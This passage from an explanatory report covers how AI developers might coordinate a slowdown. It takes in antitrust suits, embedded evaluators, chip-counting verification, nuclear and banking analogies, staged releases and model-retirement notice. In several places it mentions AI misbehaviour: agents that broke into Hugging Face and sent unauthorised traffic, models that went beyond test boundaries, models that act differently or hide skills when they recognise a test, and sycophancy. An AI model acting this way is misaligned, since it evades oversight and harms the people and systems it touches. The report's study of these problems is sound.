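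Smaller companies objected to the whole idea. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules. The French developer Mistral accused some incumbents of taking the opportunity to push for regulation that favoured them. In their *Washington Monthly* article *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

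*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by 7 October AI companies had approached both Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond a waiver for conversations. These approaches answer Woodward's complaint that nobody had been in touch, but they did not win the administration over. On 17 November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce was still asking contributors, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. No new AI law had followed by the end of November. Mandatory rules of the kind Amodei wants would bind each company separately, so the companies would not need to agree with one another on what the rules required.

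### The subscribers' class action

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they claim the four companies broke Section 1 by agreeing to slow the improvement of their models. The plaintiffs want triple damages for themselves and other subscribers, and an order stopping the alleged agreement.

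Price-fixing suits usually depend on secret meetings, but these plaintiffs say that the companies made their deal in public. They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and the replies from Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis as the acceptance, and they also cite Lehane's account of the talks. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs use Amodei's request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and OpenAI's refusal to wait for one as evidence of intent. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and they have little need to after the engineers' case.

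This use of the waiver request could discourage other companies from asking whether a plan is lawful. Asking the Justice Department privately would leave a company less exposed than publishing an essay, which is a reason to take up Woodward's offer before announcing anything.

The plaintiffs may struggle to show that there was an agreement, because the replies to the essay promised so little. "Dario is right" may be only an opinion. It is also difficult for them to show a loss. They argue that subscribers pay partly for continuing improvements, so slower improvement at the same price amounts to an overcharge. But according to Levine (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*, they concede that an agreement made in September could not yet have affected the products on sale. Anthropic's six-week delay, announced after they sued, may give them some evidence, although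 the company says it made that decision alone.

SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and invoked arbitration, which would have taken the claims against it out of court. In mid-November a judge refused to separate it, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*. The ruling does not decide whether the companies agreed to anything. As of early October, the court had scheduled its first case conference for 23 December.

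The companies also face pressure to stop. Atkins (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development* that on 12 November several nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI by the same four companies and Meta. If the nonprofits won, a court order would force the companies to stop, and subscribers could not easily call that a conspiracy.

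### A cartel, or protection for everyone's output?

Critics see a joint slowdown as a cartel with a good excuse. Training frontier models is extremely expensive, so companies that agreed to train less could save money while charging customers the same. A cartel also has to stop outsiders from selling what its members hold back, so Ferguson worries about combining an exemption, which would let the leaders slow down, with regulation, which could keep others from overtaking them. AI Central adds that a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model can pass it.

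Cohere and Mistral have their own interests here because they compete with the leading companies that want the waiver. If only the leaders slowed down, Cohere and Mistral would have a chance to catch up. Their complaint makes most sense if they expect the rules to bind them too, and the leaders have asked for binding rules.

Supporters can reply that a disaster would destroy far more output than a slowdown would. Suppose racing developers produce output worth 100 a year and run a 10% risk each year of an accident that ends production for good. An agreement cuts output to 90 a year and halves the risk. With future output discounted at 5% a year, racing is worth 100/(0.05 + 0.10), or 667, and the agreement is worth 90/(0.05 + 0.05), or 900. The agreement therefore raises the expected value of output, even though it lowers production each year until an accident happens.

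If racing carries a risk of 1% a year, it is worth 1,667 and the agreement 1,636, so the agreement leaves customers slightly worse off. The two are worth the same at a risk of 1.25%. A judge who accepted this reasoning would have to decide whether the true risk was above or below that figure, even though the estimates of the worried and sceptical groups in the forecasting study described earlier differed by a factor of more than 100. Developers making this reply would also have to overcome the engineers' case. They would have a better chance if they could show that one company's accident would shut down the whole market, which is a claim about output, than if they argued that competition tempts them to be careless.

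The disaster argument therefore works better as a reason for Congress to permit a slowdown than as a defence for companies that have already agreed on one. In the Defense Production Act of 1950, Congress let competitors make voluntary agreements sponsored by the government and use them as a defence against antitrust claims. The attorney general first had to find that no less anticompetitive agreement would achieve the same purpose. In 2020 the government used the act to let rival suppliers of medical equipment coordinate during the pandemic. A similar law for AI could add an expiry date, a ban on discussing prices, and a right for any developer to join on the same terms. It would protect companies only in the United States, and the European Commission, which fined Volkswagen and BMW, would still decide for itself whether the agreement was legal.

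## Checking that the others keep their word

A lawful agreement can still collapse if its members can't tell whether the others are keeping it. Suppose four developers promise not to start a training run above a certain size before 30 September. In July, one of them hears that one of the others has rented a new data centre. That developer may be using it to serve customers, which the agreement allows, or to begin the forbidden run. If the first developer can't find out which, moderate suspicion may be enough to make it start a large run of its own.

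### What a rival can find out

| Claim to check | Visible from outside | Visible with inside access | Not yet verifiable |
|---|---|---|---|
| No large training run is under way | Data centres, their power supply, big purchases of chips | Records of what the chips are running | That the company has no undeclared chips |
| The best internal model is no stronger than the company says | Released models | Tests of the newest versions, and how staff use them | Skills that testers fail to bring out or that the model conceals |
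| The promised safety work took place | Published reports | Code, test transcripts, incident records, staff | Whether the work made the model safe |
| The company is holding back a finished model | That the model is not on sale | Release plans and committee minutes | Whether the company would have released it without the agreement |

Even a genuine delay can go unnoticed. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's board, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked for a model's release to be delayed. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that scrutinises OpenAI's restructuring, the requests became public through the trial, and details of when and why they were made are still lacking. Rivals could not have slowed down in response to delays they didn't know about.

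Outside evaluators used to test mostly the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in in July, which arose much earlier in development. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover all its models and on how staff respond to alarms. In addition, a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo, a British evaluator of AI models, has a stake in this conclusion because it wants to do the embedded work itself, but the break-in supports its argument.

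### How nuclear operators police one another

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident damaged public trust in every nuclear plant in the country, including the well-run ones. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and that December the plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which all of them joined. Joseph Rees called his history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), because one operator's accident could ruin the rest.

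INPO has several ways of influencing a badly run plant:

- **Peer inspections.** Roughly every two years, INPO staff and experienced people borrowed from other operators spend about two weeks at a plant. They watch the crews at work as well as reading the paperwork.
- **Confidential ratings.** INPO grades each plant from 1 (best) to 5 and gives the company a detailed report. It keeps both from the public, partly so that staff will speak openly.
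- **Pressure through chief executives.** Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives the rating of every plant. Those with poor ratings were embarrassed in front of the people whose businesses they were endangering.
- **Insurance.** The operators insure one another's plants through a mutual company, which requires INPO membership and takes the ratings into account when it sets premiums.
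- **A regulator.** The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can fine an operator or close a plant, so a company that ignores INPO risks having to deal with the NRC.

Emergency shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much.

INPO repeatedly criticised Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, during the 1980s and pressed the executives of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, but they did too little. On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then judged the company's recovery plan inadequate. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, bypassed the executives and told the company's board that the plant was an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. Philadelphia Electric's chairman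 and president soon left, and the plant restarted in 1989 under new management.

INPO had known for years that Peach Bottom was badly run, but it could not make the company act. The government had already closed the plant when Pate's letter reached the board, which must have added to the letter's effect. Inspectors can also miss problems. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking acid ate almost all the way through the reactor vessel's lid, and neither INPO nor the NRC caught it before workers found the hole in 2002.

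Like the nuclear operators, AI developers are few, they understand one another's work, and an accident at one can bring suspicion on all. Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. But AI developers have a weaker common interest than the nuclear operators, because a customer who loses faith in OpenAI can switch to Anthropic.

The differences between nuclear power and AI are larger than the similarities. Most American electricity companies in 1979 had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer could inspect another company's plant without learning much of competitive value. An Anthropic engineer inspecting an OpenAI training run might learn things worth billions of dollars. INPO could also draw on decades of experience with reactors, especially the navy's, while AI evaluators have far less experience to draw on. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher,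 described the testing of several AI systems working together as "a mess" in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

AI developers have no mutual insurer that could raise their premiums, and no American regulator can stop a training run the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Peach Bottom nuclear plant. California sued OpenAI in November over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The suit may give developers a reason to be careful, but a court is likely to take much longer to act than the NRC did.

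### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September, Amodei promised embedded evaluators who would check whether Anthropic followed its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess both its models and how it trains them.

The first evaluator Anthropic named was Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for the work directly and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer they assess. Accenture could lose much more than the evaluation fee if Faculty's findings upset Anthropic, though Faculty may still do honest work. Anthropic was also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund the work themselves.

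In late November, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. One of them, METR, reportedly has the employee-like access he had promised.

The right to publish took longer to settle. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But as recently as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had already worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. A rival therefore has more reason to trust a favourable report from an evaluator that did not need Anthropic's approval to publish.

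### Evaluators inside OpenAI

Altman had matched Amodei's pledge within hours. On 16 November OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it gets |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people on site for four months, with access to agreed models, periods and questions |
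| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks on site from early December, with a handful of models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Use of its own analysis tools, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides the equipment. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides on requests for more access. Transluce controls the content of its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information. Transluce also may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the ones a rival would most want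 to know about. The unredacted findings go to OpenAI's board safety committee, and Transluce will publish a list of the requests OpenAI declined.

METR refuses payment for risk assessments, though it accepts access to models and free use of them, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Refusing payment removes one reason to please the developer, but an evaluator that offends the developer may still lose access. METR tested GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in 2023, but then seems to have had no special access for some time, according to the LessWrong post *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*.

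Apollo Research secured the right to explain in public what limited its work, which its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls "meta-transparency". OpenAI also agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). But OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to about confidential matters, and Apollo can publish what those employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

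Those employees may be nervous. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the three, its assessors may now hear less from staff.

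The pilots fall short of what Altman promised. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. This is the biggest gap for coordination, because the assessors could learn a great deal about OpenAI's models and still be unable to tell Anthropic whether OpenAI had kept a promise to pause.

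In early December, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained that OpenAI was not giving evaluators the access it had promised and had reduced the whole assessment to "part of a model's training". OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the access. He said evaluators had OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, the transcripts, the monitors and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Neither named a specific request OpenAI had refused, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026), so outsiders can't tell who is right. Researchers at Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, expect Apollo will probably have to report that it could not reach a conclusion. OpenAI and Apollo were still negotiating on 5 December.

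### What outsiders have managed to check

METR has already examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), it assessed the risk that AI agents used inside these companies might pursue goals their makers did not intend. Each company let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. METR states that the companies' redactions left out nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise in the report.

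METR's assessment is the closest anyone has come to the mutual auditor that Alaga and Schuett proposed, since METR examined four rivals during the same month. But METR had no power to stop anyone's work, and SpaceXAI did not take part. The assessment also ended on 16 March, four months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so a six-month agreement needs someone checking throughout.

Evaluators can also publish findings that are unfavorable to a developer. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. After seeing additional confidential material, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the report did not adequately support this claim. The review did not show that the risk was high, but METR publicly rejected Anthropic's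 reasoning even though it depends on the company for access.

Time also limits these checks, because access to every transcript helps little if nobody has time to read them. The team that investigated the Hugging Face incident had three researchers and six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

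OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their tests of each other's models in August 2025, having relaxed some outer safeguards for the purpose. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models* reported the main findings:

- Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were aligned as well as its own models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 showed some worrying behaviour, especially when testers tried to misuse them.
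- OpenAI found that Claude 4 models were good at following the right instructions when instructions conflicted, but did less well against attempts to get round the safeguards trained into them.
- Anthropic found that models from both companies were inclined to flatter users.

A rival has the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them, so its praise is more convincing than a company's praise of itself. But the tests left out models that were not yet public, including GPT-5, which OpenAI released that same month, so they could not have shown whether either company was hiding a stronger model.

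### A common examiner

The White House Accord allows each developer to pick its own evaluators and negotiate its own terms, which makes it hard for rivals to compare the results. A shared standards body, like the one Hassabis wants the industry to set up, could apply the same tests to everyone and stop developers from choosing a lenient examiner.

In September, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were discussing a body that might set checkpoints for developers to pass as their models became more powerful, according to International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026), which cited The Information. By early December, there was no public sign that the three had founded it. If they do, they will have to decide whether the body can demand access and whether its members can overrule its findings.

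*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* points to Euro NCAP, which has published independent crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but carmakers take part because good ratings help them sell cars. A similar body could rate released AI models, and customers could ask to see its ratings before buying. It would be less useful for checking that developers are keeping to a pause, because it couldn't buy an unreleased model to test the way a crash-tester can buy a car.

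A common examiner would also need rules on when to publish. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for assessors, issued in September, ask for time to fix problems before assessors make them public. Such a delay is sensible for a security flaw, which criminals could exploit, but less so for a broken promise. If a developer secretly starts a forbidden run and the examiner waits three months to report it, the others lose three months.

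### Counting chips

Evaluators can work only where they are invited, but large data centres are hard to hide. Training a frontier model takes a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of specialised chips, which a handful of companies design and manufacture. Parties to an agreement could declare their chips. Inspectors could then check these declarations against sales records and power use, and count the machines in person.

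Suppose an agreement limits training runs to 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, and a developer has 100,000 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second. Together they perform about 8.6 × 10²⁴ a day, so they would reach the limit in about 58 days. If the developer hid 5,000 chips from the inspectors, those chips alone would take 20 times as long, or more than three years. Inspectors therefore don't have to find every chip. But if someone discovered a training method that needed only a tenth as many calculations, the hidden chips could produce an equally capable model in about four months, so the parties would have to revise the limit as methods improved.

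*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check what chips are being used for, which counting them doesn't show. Chips would occasionally save a record of the model they were working on. The developer would give inspectors an account of its training runs, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of the training to see whether the account matched the records. They could check a random sample of chips. If a forbidden run used 5% of the declared chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

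Inspectors could count chips and measure a building's power use with existing methods if the developer let them in. Records that a developer could not fake and that would not expose its secrets still need research and testing. Reinforcement learning is particularly hard to identify because the model spends much of its time producing answers, which can look much like serving customers. None of these checks would show whether a developer had done the safety work it promised, so they could support evaluators but not replace them.

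### Trade secrets and the bank supervisor

Developers object that evaluators could carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reported that the measures under discussion included having a developer's employees watch the embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at more than one developer at a time. The worry is reasonable, but applying that bar to whole organisations would make it harder to compare developers. An organisation could instead keep a separate team at each developer and let the teams share only their verdicts.

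Sending models out for testing also has dangers. OpenAI (2026) disclosed in August that its models' activity had gone beyond the intended boundaries during cyber tests by two outside partners. This is a good reason to have evaluators work on the developer's premises under strict security, but it doesn't justify withholding the evidence they need.

Amodei cites bank supervision as a precedent for embedded evaluators. Government examiners work inside the largest American banks, where they can read loan files and internal risk reports that would be useful to competitors. The law forbids them to disclose what they learn, and banks continue to compete. A developer can likewise show an evaluator its secrets without publishing them. The evaluator need only tell rivals whether the developer kept its promise, broke it, or did not provide enough evidence to judge.

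Technical measures can protect secrets too. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes a pilot in which an outside evaluator tested a Google model without letting Google see the test questions, so the company could not prepare the model for them.

But bank supervisors have a legal right to the bank's records, and the bank cannot choose or dismiss them. Until laws requiring audits take effect, an embedded evaluator has only a contract. Supervisors also sometimes fail, as the inspectors at Peach Bottom did, to make a company fix problems they know about. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its own supervisors had found serious problems but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

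Developers also have to agree in advance what happens when an evaluator cannot tell whether one of them kept its promise. If they treat this as a pass, a developer that has cheated can protect itself by restricting the evaluator's access. If they treat it as a breach, one disputed redaction could end the agreement. They could instead give the developer two weeks to show the missing evidence to a second examiner, and release the other developers from their promises if it refuses.

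## Preparing customers before a release or a retirement

An evaluator can report that a developer broke its promise, but customers decide whether the developer loses business over it. They can put off adopting a model, ask for evidence before they buy, or move their spending to a developer that holds back. But each customer fears falling behind competitors that adopt the model first.

Developers can ease this pressure by letting customers prepare before a general release and by warning them well before retiring a model.

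### Releasing a model in stages

A developer that releases a model in stages starts with a few selected users and limits them to a stated purpose. It then studies what they find and decides whether to let more people in.

The best-known case is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic believed the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, so a general release would have helped attackers before anyone had fixed the flaws. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company therefore gave the model to organisations that maintain important software, only for defensive work such as searching their own systems for weaknesses. It also offered them up to $100 million in free use.

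| 2026 | Who could use the model or its successors |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, once they met security requirements |
| 9 June | The public, in a version with safeguards called Fable 5; a small vetted group, in a less restricted version called Mythos 5 |
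| Summer | Nobody for a time, after a US export-control order; then a set of American organisations regained Mythos 5 |
| 6 October | Project members and other security teams that pass vetting, through a programme with three levels of access |
| 9 November | Vetted security teams and life scientists, in Mythos 5.2 |

Anthropic reported that by 22 May the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Repairs went more slowly in open-source software, which often depends on volunteers. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75, or 14%. For flaws of every severity, the Cloud Security Alliance put the share patched at about 6%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

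Those figures date from only six weeks into the project, and more patches were probably on the way. But companies using a weaker public model on their own code had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, so the limit was the number of people available to make repairs. In August Anthropic offered another $35 million in credits for open-source security (*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*), but credits cover use of the model, not maintainers' time.

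In Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost nothing had been patched, that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without details, and that Mythos was no better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* compared results on about fifteen cyber benchmarks and judged the model a major advance in exploiting flaws. Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, so both may be right. Anthropic has a good reason to keep unpatched flaws secret, but outsiders can't check most of its claims until later.

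The decision to widen access was also hard to follow. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Fable 5 came out a week later. Anthropic may have finished the safeguards in that week, but it had not named a test in the announcement that they had to pass, so customers could not have planned for the release date.

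Members also gained an advantage over competitors outside the project. Anthropic wrote that the project gave important defenders "an asymmetric advantage" over attackers, but two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, and rivals outside the project had to protect their customers without the model. Anthropic chose most of the June group because it estimated that an attack on any one of them could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible test of need, though it will nearly always favour large organisations. A developer can limit the unfairness by applying the same test to members' direct competitors and by setting an end date for exclusive access, which would also reduce the antitrust risk.

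In September, OpenAI restricted some of GPT-6 Astra's abilities instead of withholding the whole model. Most customers got a version that refuses advanced hacking requests, while a small group of testers got the full cyber capabilities, according to Axios. According to its *Changelog*, OpenAI already had Daybreak, a programme for approved defenders with a Blue tier for most defensive work and a separate Red tier. In November, OpenAI added GPT-6 Cyber, which approved users can run against flaws in authorised test environments.

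With OpenAI's approach, ordinary customers don't have to wait long for harmless abilities, but the safeguards must detect every dangerous request. By contrast, only partners had access to Mythos Preview in April, so an attacker would first have had to break into a partner's account. Anthropic moved to OpenAI's approach with Fable 5. Releasing a model to a closed group first, and then to the public with some features restricted, gives defenders a head start and lets the developer test its safeguards before the public can attack them.

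### How OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT. Users protested, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers had needed more time to move their work and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised plenty of notice before any future retirement (Nairametrics, *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT-4o on February 13*, 2026).

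OpenAI has since withdrawn the model in steps, some of which concern the API, the service businesses use to build a model into their own software.

| What OpenAI withdrew | Announced | Withdrawal date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ChatGPT version of GPT-4o in the API | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 91 days |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| The last two standard versions in the API | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 92 days |

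Fifteen days is not much notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, but that is still a lot of people, and they are probably the ones who rely on it most. Business, enterprise and education customers could keep GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*.

OpenAI's stated reasons for withdrawing GPT-4o were low usage and improvements in newer models, and neither required it to hurry. The Decoder noted that the model was known for trying to please people and that some users had become attached to it. If OpenAI thought this was harming them, it had a case for withdrawing the model quickly, because longer notice would have prolonged the harm.

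The API withdrawal matters more to businesses. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave GPT-5 and o3 customers exactly six months but GPT-4o customers about three. OpenAI published the dates without explaining the difference. One customer complained on the OpenAI Developer Community forum of a shutdown "without required notice".

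### What developers promise about retirement

| Supplier | Minimum notice or service life | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models, three for specialised versions | Safety or compliance; previews may get only two weeks |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Some cloud services set their own dates |
| Microsoft | Retirement 18 months after launch | Emergency retirement for security or compliance problems |

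Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists every notice the company has given. Customers got about six months' notice in January and June 2025. For every retirement date announced since December 2025, they have got 60 to 62 days, which is at or just above the 60-day minimum. Anthropic partly makes up for this by publishing the earliest possible retirement date for each current model, usually a year after launch. For Claude Opus 5.5, that date is 22 September 2027. A hospital that needs four months to test a replacement should start by late May 2027, because a 60-day notice might not arrive until July.

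In *Model retirements*, Microsoft also promises a period in which customers can run the old model and its replacement side by side. This is more useful than the same period with the old model alone, because customers can compare the two models on the same work.

Besides giving notice before it retires a model, Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. Its reasons included the needs of users and researchers and the possibility that models have interests. Keeping the weights costs little and makes retirement reversible, but the promise gives customers no right to use a preserved model. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 in January 2026 and still offers it to paying subscribers, but *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* does not commit the company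 to doing the same for other models. The promise to keep weights would also lapse if Anthropic closed, which is when customers might need it most.

### What to settle before rebuilding around a model

A business customer has the most bargaining power before it reorganises its work around a model. It should settle six things before that reorganisation, some with the supplier and some internally.

| Term | What to write down |
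|---|---|
| Notice of changes | A fixed version of the model, a period of overlap with its replacement, and a stated reason for any shorter notice |
| Tested fallback | What takes over, how quickly, and when somebody last tried it |
| Staff skills | How many people can do the work without the model, and how often they practise |
| Incident reporting | How soon the supplier must warn the customer, counted from the first signs of trouble |
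| Right to stop | Who can switch the model off without asking permission or incurring a penalty |
| Liability | Who compensates people harmed by a mistake, and up to what amount |

Customers need a fallback as well as notice from the supplier, because the supplier may get no notice itself. The export-control order stopped all access to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so a customer that had chosen one as the fallback for the other would have lost both. A fallback should come from a different company or be something the customer controls, such as an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

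Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims a day, and a model settles 800 of them. If the model becomes unavailable and the fallback takes ten working days to set up, 8,000 claims pile up. A fallback that can settle 880 claims a day reduces the backlog by only 80 a day, so clearing it takes 100 working days. If the insurer has rehearsed the switch and makes it in one day, the backlog is 800 claims and takes ten working days to clear.

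Staff may be part of the fallback, but only if they still know the work, as Ford learned after its experienced engineers left. The insurer could have each handler settle a few ordinary claims a week without the model, and ask them which claims would be hardest to take back from it.

The wording of a duty to report incidents also matters. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of their agents' unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand its significance until an audit in July. If the duty had been to report within three days of confirming an incident, the deadline would not have started until July, and customers would have been uninformed for two months.

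A right to stop AI agents is of little use if nobody knows which ones are running. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a survey in which 82% of organisations had found unapproved AI agents, though they warn that a company that sells control tools commissioned it. They suggest giving each agent a named owner, a written purpose, limited permissions and an expiry date.

If the contract has no liability clause, the customer may bear most of the loss. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. Software suppliers often limit their liability to about a year's fees, which could be far less than the cost of thousands of wrongly rejected claims.

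### Can buyers start a race to the top?

Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that customers' questions could make developers compete to be trustworthy. A bank or hospital can use a model in important decisions only as fast as it can defend those decisions, so it will prefer a developer that can show who checked the model, who could have stopped it and who is responsible for the result. Rosenbacke and colleagues expect the first developer that can show this to be the first to make sales.

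The argument can work in theory. Suppose two developers split a market worth 100, and proper answers cost a developer 5. Suppose also that buyers who account for a share *s* of spending will choose the developer that answers if only one does. A developer then gains 50*s* in revenue by answering alone and loses 50*s* by staying silent when its rival answers. Once *s* is above 10%, answering pays whatever the rival does. Both developers then answer and split the market as before, each 5 poorer, and either would lose money by stopping.

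If buyers asked for a delay that cost a developer 20, *s* would have to exceed 40%, so customers are much more likely to get disclosure than a slower pace. Even disclosure depends on whether customers can recognise a bad answer, because a developer that can satisfy them with a well-written page costing 1 will not spend 5 on a good answer. Rosenbacke and colleagues would accept an answer only if it includes a responsible person, a date, a number that somebody else can measure, and either a stop that someone has used or tested or an admission that nobody has.

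Buyers also have a collective-action problem. An insurer that insists on answers from developers pays for the checking and may have to do without the best model, while its competitors benefit from any improvement. Rosenbacke and colleagues concede that if buyers, insurers and investors do not act on the answers, a developer that goes first gets nothing for the expense. They offer historical parallels but no evidence that a developer has won sales this way. Three of the four also work on tools for the kind of review they recommend. They collected fifty older safeguards, such as referees and product recalls, and found that almost all began with one party adopting one rule. But their list includes only safeguards that survived, so we can't tell from it how many similar first steps failed.

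The GPT-4o protest shows that paying customers can change a developer's mind quickly, but they used that influence to get a product back. Buyers can also punish restraint. In February 2026 the US Defense Department moved to exclude Anthropic from its supply chain after the company refused to let its models be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A government could reward restraint just as forcefully by putting questions about safety into its contracts.

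Insurers have a better reason than most buyers to check the answers, because they pay when something goes wrong. From 1866 the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, and owners who wanted cover had to allow the inspections. Some insurers have begun by avoiding AI risk. Since January 2026 American insurers have been able to use standard wording to exclude generative AI from general liability policies. An exclusion may make a customer more cautious, but it treats careful and careless developers alike. Insurers could charge careful developers lower premiums once they had enough records of losses to tell the two groups apart.

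### Preparation that exists only on paper

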